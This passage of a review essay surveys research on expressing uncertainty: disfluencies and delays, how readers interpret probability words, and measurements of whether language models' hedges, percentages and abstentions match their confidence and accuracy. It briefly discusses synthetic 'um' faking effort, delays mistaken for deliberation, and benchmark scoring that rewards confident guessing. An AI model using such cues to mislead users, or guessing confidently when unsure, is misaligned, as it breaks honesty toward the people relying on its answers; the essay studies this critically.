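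It doesn't contradict the robot study, because the two studies measured different things. Bellinghausen and colleagues asked how certain a single answer sounded, whereas Jacka and colleagues asked how capable the agent seemed overall and did not measure perceived doubt. A listener could easily think an agent is unsure of one answer but generally competent. A human expert who hesitates over a hard question may give the same two impressions.

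### Whether a machine's "um" is a performance

The competence result also raises an ethical problem, because the agent's "um" was recorded in advance and didn't reflect any difficulty in finding a word. Even so, that agent's competence ratings stayed high while the fluent agent's fell. Jacka and colleagues warn that using disfluencies this way could undermine transparency and users' autonomy in healthcare, education or finance, where people need to judge a system's understanding accurately.

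Even if a synthetic "um" had no effect on ratings, someone might object that it imitates effort that never took place. When a person hesitates, the sound may be a by-product of searching for the answer. A speech synthesiser does no such search, and can say "1698" as smoothly as any other date.

The best reply is that a developer could tie the hesitation to measured confidence. For example, an assistant with a voice could answer the lighthouse question ten times internally before speaking. If nine or ten of the answers were "1698", it would say the date with falling pitch. If seven were, it would use a moderate rise, and if only four were, it would add an "uh" and a stronger rise. The listener would then hear a signal that varies with the model's uncertainty, much as a percentage would, without any extra words.

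How far this answers the objection depends partly on whether "um" is a symptom of trouble in speaking or a word. If it is a symptom, the machine is still faking it, however accurate the message is. Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are ordinary words. If they are right, the machine's "uh" is no more fake than its "probably", and all that matters is whether the machine uses it truthfully.

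A synthetic voice reveals only what its developer chose to reveal, so even a truthful "um" would not slip out involuntarily, as a human one can. It would also have to track the assistant's accuracy, as a written hedge must, and listeners would have to know that it meant something. Users who had heard other assistants say "um" just to seem friendly would have good reason to ignore it.

### Delay, the cue that survives in text

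A text-only assistant can reply slowly, though it can't raise its pitch. Delay is the only cue from speech that reaches the reader without being typed, and researchers have tested how people interpret it.

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. In the third, 486 people imagined being sales officers who received forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm. Some forecasts came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". Participants rated slow human forecasts as more accurate than fast ones, at 4.85 against 3.34 on a seven-point scale. They rated the algorithm's slow forecasts as slightly less accurate than its fast ones, at 4.69 against 4.91.

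People took slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms. About 81% said that forecasting sales was difficult for a human, and about 79% said that it was easy for an algorithm. They seemed to expect effort on a difficult task to produce a better forecast, but an algorithm's effort on an easy task had no clear relationship with how accurate they thought its forecast was. In two further experiments, Efendić and colleagues varied the difficulty by telling participants that the forecaster had either plenty of information or very little. When the task was difficult, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate on average.

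The results for humans seem to clash with the trivia studies, in which listeners gave lower ratings to speakers who answered slowly. The tasks probably explain the difference. A person either remembers when a lighthouse was lit or doesn't, so a long pause suggests trouble remembering. A sales forecast has to be worked out, so a colleague who replies instantly may not have thought it through. Even between people, listeners interpret a delay according to what they think the speaker is doing.

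Participants in these experiments read about delays rather than waiting through them, including in the fifth study, where 236 people judged 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow. Participants rated the slow algorithm as less accurate and less persuasive, and the gap grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the last.

### Waiting for a chatbot

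Results differed when people actually waited for a chatbot. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks to do with a version of GPT-4o. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). Trust ratings did not differ reliably.

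Tan and colleagues also asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45% described little or no effect, about 31% believed the model was "thinking" or "processing", and 14% suspected a technical problem such as a poor connection. Two coders sorted the replies into seven themes, none of which was that the model was unsure of its answer. People in a text chat seem to interpret a pause as care or a fault. But the tasks had no single right answer, and a long wait for a fact, such as a date, might suggest doubt more readily than a long wait for a slogan.

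Presenting a chatbot's delay as "thinking" encourages people to interpret the delay charitably. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants commonly took visible thinking time as a sign of effort. When the chatbot offered expertise, they described the thinking as work towards a good suggestion, and seeing it led them to report more trust in the chatbot's advice.

*Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a large field study, separates the wording of an answer from its timing. It uses votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site sometimes replaced a new answer with a stored one that the same model had given to the same question. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, over a median of 4.3 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for stored ones. Among 265 texts that received votes in both forms,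 the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once.

Voters could also attach labels to their choice, and they were 7 percentage points more likely to call the instant version incorrect. Because the text was held constant, this difference reflected the delivery rather than the accuracy of the answer. Part of the penalty came from the contrast with an answer still appearing beside it, but instant answers also received fewer thumbs-up when both answers on the screen were instant.

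Chen and colleagues used 324,029 conversations to study answers slowed by congestion. The slower answers did not win detectably more votes, and each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. People may value seeing the text unfold, because it looks like work or is easier to follow, without valuing the time it takes. That would fit the votes, but not the higher thoughtfulness ratings in Tan and colleagues' experiment, where the extra time came before the first word. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains their results.

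A delay can also help by giving the user time to think, even if it conveys nothing about the system. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, suggest slowing down algorithms that inform important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole. This is an argument for delaying every answer, not only the doubtful ones.

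### Why a slow reply need not mean doubt

A model's response time depends on many things besides its confidence. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so a date it is unsure of appears as quickly as one it is sure of. A longer answer takes longer because it has more tokens, even if the model was confident in each one.

Other users also affect the wait. Until October 2026, one slow model on the compar:IA server held up everybody's replies, including those from other companies' models. A very fast reply can be just as uninformative. On that site, it often meant that someone had asked the same question within the past few days, and stored answers appeared equally quickly whether they were right or wrong.

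Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are a harder case. They may write more when a question is difficult, so the length of the wait could carry some information. But a long wait might equally mean that the problem had many steps and the model checked them all. Chen and colleagues also note that these models are slow and capable, so a user who compares a quick model with a slow one may find the slow one right more often.

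A developer could try to use delay to signal uncertainty, as with a synthetic "um", by making the assistant wait longer before answering when its measured confidence is low. Tan and colleagues describe response time as something designers can tune, with ethical implications. Their results suggest that this use would backfire, because readers who took the wait for deliberation would think the least reliable answers were the most thoughtful.

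## How readers turn probability words into numbers

A word such as "likely" plainly expresses probability, unlike a delay, but readers still have to decide how much. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how they do this by giving people a phrase and asking what number from 0 to 100 it means. Because the experimenter points out the phrase and participants have no assistant's answer to accept or reject, the task tests only how people understand the phrase, not whether they would notice it or act on it.

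*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 21 articles published from 1967 to 2018 and analysed the 35 phrases tested in at least four of them. On average, people took "impossible" to mean 7% and "definite" to mean 95%, with the other phrases spread fairly evenly between them. "Perhaps" averaged 50% and the next phrase up, "reasonably possible", averaged 62%, so none of the 35 phrases suits a claim that is only slightly more likely than not.

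The standard errors of these four averages were only two to four percentage points, but results differed significantly between studies for 29 of the 35 phrases. The other six phrases had only four studies each, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Vogel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which individuals' estimates for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

People agree much more on how to rank probability phrases than on what numbers they stand for. One study found that British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases similarly but gave them considerably different numbers. Individuals also tend to be consistent in how they use a phrase. A reader can therefore usually tell that an assistant's "very likely" is stronger than its "likely" without knowing what number either stands for.

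### Five thousand readings of "likely"

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis were small, with a median of 70 participants, and about half used students. A much larger set of judgements comes from the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, whose *CAPphrase* (2026) describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, presented in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the averages and the range left after removing the lowest and highest tenth of the answers. The table shows 12 of the phrases.

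| Phrase | Median | Mean | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 5 | 9.2 | 1–20 |
| Remote chance | 5 | 8.7 | 1–20 |
| Improbable | 10 | 13.4 | 1–30 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 19.0 | 5–30 |
| Might happen | 40 | 40.0 | 15–60 |
| About even | 50 | 50.0 | 50–50 |
| Better than even | 60 | 58.1 | 51–65 |
| Realistic possibility | 60 | 57.0 | 25–80 |
| Likely | 75 | 72.6 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 75 | 71.4 | 60–85 |
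| Highly likely | 90 | 85.3 | 75–95 |
| Almost certain | 95 | 94.0 | 90–99 |

Participants agreed closely on what "about even" and "almost certain" meant, but much less on several phrases in between. "Realistic possibility" had the largest standard deviation, at 20.5 points, twice that of "likely". Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British officials define the phrase as a 40–50% chance. The median estimate among participants was 60%.

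The figures are less exact than they look. More than half of the estimates were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. Thimons's calculation also covers all 98,306 answers, including the extreme ones that Kucharski's analysis removes as possible misreadings. Some people may have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", which could explain why the mean for "highly unlikely" is nearly double its median. The participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers and highly educated, and Thimons suspects that many meet such phrases at work, so the general public might disagree more about what the phrases mean.

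### "Possible" and other awkward words

Vogel and colleagues pooled more results for "possible" than for any other phrase, yet its meaning is among the least settled. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe Mosteller and Youtz's (1990) synthesis of 20 studies, in which the answers split into one group near zero and another near 50%. Part of the disagreement comes from the word's literal sense, which rules out only a probability of zero. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) reports that some participants used that sense.

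The number readers assign to a phrase also depends on the event it refers to. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave the same phrase a higher number for common events than for rare ones. Participants also took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally prevalent. An assistant that calls several side effects "possible" with the same level of confidence may therefore leave readers with a different probability for each.

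Readers also give opposite phrases probabilities that add up to less than 100%. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* cites a 1967 study in which "quite likely" averaged 79% and "quite unlikely" 11%, a total of 90%. In Kucharski's quiz, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 92%. In the lighthouse answer, if the assistant writes that 1698 is the likely year, the average reader gives 1698 a probability of 73%. If it writes instead that any other year is unlikely, the average reader gives the other years 19%, which leaves 81% for 1698.

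### Defining the words in advance

One solution is to define each word or phrase numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability above 66%, "very likely" as above 90%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested whether readers recover these meanings. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some had no guidance, some could consult the official table, and others saw the number in the sentence itself, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". Readers without guidance tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the number in the sentence produced better agreement than providing the table or giving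 no guidance.

Later researchers derived ranges for the same words from readers' own judgements, and these were far from the official definitions. "Likely" covered 40–75% by one method and 45–65% by another, so most or all of its everyday range lay below the official minimum of 66%. "Very likely" began at 75% or 65%, compared with an official minimum of 90%. Participants in Kucharski's quiz gave "likely" higher numbers, perhaps because they were more used to such language, or because they saw the phrase on its own rather than in a sentence about the climate.

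Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with 924 people, using the probability phrases of the US intelligence agencies. Some participants saw the official range in brackets after each phrase. Others could click to open a table or hover over the phrase to see its range, and a control group had no guidance. Only the brackets helped substantially, raising the average correspondence with the official ranges from 32% to 66%.

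These results suggest that defining "likely" on a help page, or in a box that appears when the user points at the word, will change few readers' interpretations. Putting a number in the sentence has a much larger effect, but even then agreement was far from complete. A range in brackets may also be too wide to be useful, since "likely (above 66%)" covers anything from about two in three to near certainty.

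### The same number, pointing opposite ways

In the quiz, "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" had the same median, 5%, and the middle 80% of answers covered the same range for both. An assistant could use either phrase to describe the risk that its date for the lighthouse is wrong. However, "There is a remote chance that this date is wrong" draws attention to the error and sounds like a reason to check, while "It is highly unlikely that this date is wrong" sounds like permission to use the date because it emphasizes the absence of an error.

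Positive probability phrases, such as "a small chance" or "some possibility", point towards the event happening, while negative ones, such as "unlikely" or "doubtful", point towards it not happening. Psychologists call this property directionality. A simple test is to add "because" and see how people finish the sentence. They tend to complete "There is a small chance that the treatment will work, because …" with reasons why it might work, and "It is unlikely that the treatment will work, because …" with reasons why it won't.

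Directionality can change decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999) found that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although they assigned the two phrases similar probabilities. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews what verbal phrases convey besides probability.

A judgement task that records only numbers cannot detect any of this. It would treat the two sentences about the lighthouse as equivalent, although one is in effect advice to check and the other is advice not to bother. The developer may not have intended to give any advice. Percentages reduce the problem but do not remove it, because "5% likely to be wrong" and "95% likely to be right" also emphasise different outcomes.

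### A 70% answer and a 75% threshold

Suppose an assistant's measured confidence that the lighthouse was first lit in 1698 is 70%. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn such figures into hedges, using a conversion table that draws on the averages from Vogel and colleagues. The table assigns "likely" to confidence above 55% and up to 70%, so the assistant would write, "It is likely that the lighthouse was first lit in 1698."

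The readers are volunteers writing labels for a museum. If the year seems at least 75% likely to be right, each will copy it without checking. If the assistant had written "70%", every volunteer who followed the rule would check.

With "likely", the volunteers split, even though they have all read the same sentence and are following the same rule. If they interpret the word as the quiz participants did, the middle 80% of them will take it to mean a probability between 60% and 85%. The median is 75%, so at least half will put the probability at 75% or higher and copy the year, while the others will check it.

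The size of the split depends on the exact rule. If the volunteers copied only when the probability was *above* 75%, at most half would copy, because anyone who read "likely" as exactly 75% would now check. With a threshold of 65%, the assistant's 70% would be high enough to copy, but at least a tenth of the volunteers would read "likely" as 60% or less and check unnecessarily.

The assistant also uses the same word for different levels of confidence, so readers can't tell them apart. At 56%, it would still write "likely", and at least half of the volunteers would still copy the year under the original rule. Adding the IPCC's definition wouldn't solve this problem, because its range of 66% to 100% includes values both above and below 75%.

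The example assumes that the volunteers notice "likely", turn it into a number and compare that number with a threshold. Judgement tasks show only that people can turn such words into numbers when asked. To find out how hedges change people's reliance on answers, researchers need experiments that attach hedges to complete answers.

### Words to give, numbers to receive

The museum example supports printing the percentage, and readers often say they would prefer one. Speakers, however, often prefer words, a mismatch that Erev and Cohen (1990) called the preference paradox. Vogel and colleagues cite a 1988 study that found the same pattern in medicine. Physicians preferred to describe probabilities in words, while patients preferred to receive health information in numbers.

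Ulmer and colleagues report exceptions to this pattern: speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tend to prefer numbers, especially when the consequences are serious. This conflicts with the 1988 result for physicians. Speakers' preferences evidently depend on the situation, and medical practice may also have changed in the three decades between the studies.

Words are easier for a speaker, who can rarely calculate an exact probability and may not want to defend one. A reader who has to make a decision can compare a number with a threshold, as the volunteers did. The speaker's side of the paradox applies less to a text-only assistant, because software can calculate a figure from repeated samples. The developer may still prefer a vague word, since it is harder to show that "likely" was wrong than that "90%" was.

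Readers may prefer numbers without understanding them, and Ulmer and colleagues note that people with weak numerical skills may misinterpret them. Satisfaction with probability words is also poor evidence that readers understand them as intended. Vogel and colleagues cite research suggesting that most people don't realise how ambiguous these words are, or how differently others interpret them, so a reader who takes "likely" to mean 85% may see no reason to ask for a figure.

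### How models interpret the same phrases

An assistant's words could mislead even a typical reader if the model associates them with different numbers than the reader does. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 language models, ranging from small open models such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the judgement task that psychologists give people. Each model rated 11 phrases from 0 to 100, ten times each, and the researchers compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

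The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher numbers for most other phrases. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the upward shift may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the extra shift was only about two percentage points and may be due to chance.

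Some of the mismatch may arise because the comparison data are more than 35 years old. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% in the older human studies. The 2026 quiz, at 92%, is closer to the models. But for "probable" and "improbable", the quiz and the older studies nearly agree, at about 85% and 84% respectively, while the models are at 91%. Changes in how people use words therefore can't explain all of the difference, although the quiz participants were not a representative sample.

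A model might also use a phrase differently when writing than when interpreting it. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points, so they would have done better by answering "50" every time. A reader who knew how one of these smaller models interpreted "likely" would still learn little about the number that led it to choose the word.

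A second comparison, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seems to find a much larger mismatch, but its values for GPT-4o reflect accuracy, not interpretation. The researchers estimated them from how often the model's answers to science questions were right when they contained each phrase, without asking it what the phrases meant. "Very likely" came out at 36% for GPT-4o and 85% for people, and "almost certain" at 68% and 92%. The model's estimates also look unstable, since plain "likely" came out at zero. The human values are open to question too, because they come from a table that puts "reasonably possible" at 50%, although Vogel and colleagues, one of its sources, report 62%.

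*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) studied the opposite task, turning numbers into words. Nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4, were given sets of simulated probabilities and asked to choose among the IPCC's seven phrases. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices were less reliable across different inputs. A model might use "likely" for one probability and "unlikely" for a higher one. The researchers call this miscalibration, but their score measures whether the phrases follow the order of the numbers, not whether answers are right. The score also penalises models that leave some of the seven phrases unused, so a low score could partly reflect a narrow vocabulary.

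Supplying the most probable value directly did not solve the problem, which suggests that the difficulty lay in choosing the words, not in summarising the data. The scores also varied with the subject of the prediction, such as floods, cancer or restaurants. Human readers adjust for the subject too, so a serious topic could distort the message twice, when the model chooses a phrase and when the reader interprets it.

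## Measurements of whether models' hedges, percentages and abstentions track accuracy

Even when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models the probability, the models did not choose reliable phrases for it. An assistant answering a factual question also has to estimate the probability itself, so its hedge can fail to match its confidence, or it can be confident in a false answer. Researchers call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is right. A model that always gives 1759 as the date of the first Eddystone lighthouse is being faithful when it states that date without hedging, even though the date is wrong.

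### Scoring a hedge against the model's other answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised the score that most later studies use. A second language model, acting as a judge, splits a reply into claims. It rates how decisively the reply puts each claim, meaning the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. The researchers then put the same question to the tested model 20 more times, and the judge counts how many of the new answers contradict each claim. The share that don't is the model's confidence. For a reply with *n* claims, where *D* is decisiveness and *C* is confidence, the score is:

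$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i - C_i|$$

Suppose an assistant writes, "The first Eddystone lighthouse was lit in 1698. I think Winstanley built it." Six of the 20 new answers give another year, so the model's confidence in 1698 is 0.7, but the unhedged wording has a decisiveness of 1. Only one new answer names another builder, so the confidence in Winstanley is 0.95, while "I think" might get a decisiveness of 0.6. The wording is therefore too decisive about the year by 0.30 and not decisive enough about the builder by 0.35. The reply's score is one minus the average of these gaps, or 0.675.

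Models are confident in many of their answers, so a model could get a high average score without ever hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort the replies into ten bins by confidence and weight each bin equally. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which they treat as the baseline. But a model that worded every claim as if it were 50% likely would score about 0.75, because its wording would differ from its confidence by only 0.25 on average. This is the highest score a model can get by hedging without regard to its confidence. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that the model hedges more, not that it hedges the claims it is less confident in.

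In the 2024 tests, five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when they received no special instructions, and they hedged none of their answers. The questions came from PopQA, which often asks about obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which uses real search queries. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the relationship between decisiveness and confidence was still weak.

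Better instructions help somewhat. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that prompts about a model's awareness of its own uncertainty raised average scores by up to 0.30 over no such instruction. Yet newer models still score modestly with these prompts. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used them on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 0.61 and 0.70 across ten datasets. (They used a revised score, meant to be fairer to models whose confidence covers a narrow range, so the 0.75 ceiling for uninformative hedging may not carry over exactly.)

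All these scores are based on how people interpret hedges. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way, such as regularly using "perhaps" for answers it is nearly sure of, and readers who learned that usage could then infer its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models and 11 datasets. They averaged a model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used a given hedge, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

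Within one dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. When the averages came from one dataset and the new sentences from another, GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a stable order across datasets, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So with many of these models, a user can learn something from whether there is a hedge, but little from whether it is "perhaps" or "probably".

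### Training models to hedge faithfully

Eikema and colleagues built training data with their conversion table, which turned 70% into "likely" in the museum example. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how far each answer agreed with the other nine, and rewrote it with the matching hedge. They then trained the model further on its own rewritten answers. They didn't need to supply correct answers, because they aimed to change only how the model talked about its beliefs. The training took about two and a half hours on one processor.

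The faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, rose on PopQA from 0.52 (just above what uninformative hedging could achieve) to 0.78. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. A version that predicted a number instead of writing a hedge scored 0.81, so neither format seems much harder to learn than the other.

The trained model labelled more than half of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sampled reply was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A reader would take that as a fact about Michell, but the low confidence reflected only that the model had named a different director on nearly every attempt. At very low confidence, "I don't know" would be shorter and less misleading.

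Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies and training makes the better ones more likely. Their models wrote a confidence score after each sentence and earned rewards for matching that score to the agreement among samples, answering correctly and using the right format. In a new step, they also asked the model how faithful it thought its scores were. Training reinforced replies with above-average faithfulness up to twice as strongly when these self-assessments were accurate. Another model then rewrote the scores as hedges to suit the task and the reader.

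| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.70 | 78% |

"Untrained" here means without the new training. The self-assessment step made a large difference to Qwen3-8B, which scored only 0.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It made less difference to Llama, which reached 0.77 without the step. The gains also appeared on subjects far from the 2,000 PopQA questions used in training.

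The two small models ended up more faithful than the two large ones but still gave more wrong answers. Someone who needed a date and had no time to check it would do better with Gemini. Faithful hedges are most useful to people who can act on them, for instance by looking up the doubtful answers.

### Hedges and percentages against the right answers

Researchers have to assign a hedge a number before they can test whether it predicts that an answer is right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on crowdworkers' ratings to assign these numbers. They then compared hedges with percentages on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which GPT-5 mini answers only about a fifth correctly. Each cell gives the expected calibration error (lower is better), then the AUROC (0.5 is chance).

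| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge if unsure | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

Neither percentages nor hedges were consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5's percentages did this fairly well and its hedges barely did, while the reverse was true for Claude Sonnet 4. A format chosen because it works in one model could therefore easily be the worse choice for another. The AUROC figures also include abstentions, which Tao and colleagues count as zero confidence, so abstentions may account for some of the measured separation.

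Other results are just as mixed. Duan and colleagues interpreted the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 as people would, and found that the hedges predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Measures based on token probabilities often did better than the hedges. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases, strong and weak phrases matched right and wrong answers perfectly, and in others the relationship was reversed.

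More recent models look much better on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores numeric confidence. One of its measures is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column below shows what the same model would have scored if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

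| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

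The first four models clearly beat the constant, so their percentages contained information about individual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, so its users would have been better off with one fixed warning than with its percentages. A human tester had the lowest calibration error.

GPT-5 appears in both tables, with a calibration error of 0.43 on SimpleQA and 0.067 on the other test. The prompts and settings may differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions. SimpleQA has many questions that models can't answer correctly, so a model that usually states high confidence will look badly calibrated there and well calibrated on a test where it is usually right. A reported calibration error therefore applies to a particular set of questions, and users can't tell whether their own question resembles that set.

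### Whether the three formats express one state

Claude Sonnet 4's hedges tracked accuracy well, but its percentages did no better than chance on the same questions. In a person, one feeling of uncertainty can produce a pause, a "probably" and a low rating on a form. Claude Sonnet 4's results are a reason to doubt that models work the same way, and so to doubt that a developer could measure a model's uncertainty once and choose the format afterwards.

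Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared hedges, scores and abstention in one small model, Qwen3-4B, using 450 short puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the model has to say whether it is in the blue one. If the story rules out both other boxes, the pencil must be there. If it rules out only one, the right reply is that the pencil "might" be in the blue box, or "I don't know", or a confidence below 5 on a 1-to-5 scale.

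The model was always certain when it should have been. When the story left the matter open, it was wrongly certain in 14% of cases if it answered in words, 27% if it could say "I don't know", and 80% if it gave a score. The wording of the question may explain part of the 80%. The model was asked how confident it was about the answer, so it could reasonably have given a 5 to mean that it was sure the story didn't settle the matter.

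The researchers then looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to particular content. They picked 20 that were more active when the model should be uncertain and that pushed it towards words like "might". Amplifying these features corrected 32 of the 34 hedging errors they tested. It also turned 30 of 82 wrongly confident answers into "I don't know", although the researchers had used only hedges to find the features. But it corrected only one of 241 wrong scores.

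Hedging and abstention in this model therefore seem to depend partly on a shared state. The scores either don't depend on it or were already too extreme for the extra push to matter. In the cases it got wrong, the model gave "5" an average probability of 0.95. These results come from one model with four billion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, solving puzzles in which the uncertainty comes from the story rather than from a gap in the model's knowledge.

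In a larger set of small models, stated confidence also had little connection to abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given level, and separately asked how confident they were. The models answered only about six percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above that level than when it was below. Moon cautions that this measure was fragile, partly because nearly all the stated confidences were close to the maximum.

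### When an answer is worth giving

An abstention has no stated strength to compare with accuracy, so its value depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes this explicit. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the question states in advance. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

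$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model scores best on average by answering when *p* is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.) If the model's confidence in 1698 is 60%, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. At 80%, answering scores 0.2 points on average.

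*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. A right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one scores −*t*, so the expected score is *p* − *t*.

Setting *t* to zero gives plain accuracy. Mistakes then lose no points, so the expected score for answering is *p*, and even a wild guess is better than abstaining. For example, two assistants might each know 60 answers on a 100-question test and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains when it doesn't know and scores 60. The second guesses, gets eight more right, and scores 68. A ranking by accuracy puts the second assistant first, even though it gave users 32 wrong answers. A threshold of 0.75 would deduct 96 points for those mistakes, leaving it with −28.

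Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who compete on such benchmarks end up with models that guess when unsure, as if always taking an exam. Their count doesn't show how strongly this scoring affected any developer's training. The argument applies more to abstention than to hedging, because right-or-wrong grading can ignore hedges. Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, and under that kind of grading "probably 1698" scores as well as "1698".

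### Abstaining without discrimination

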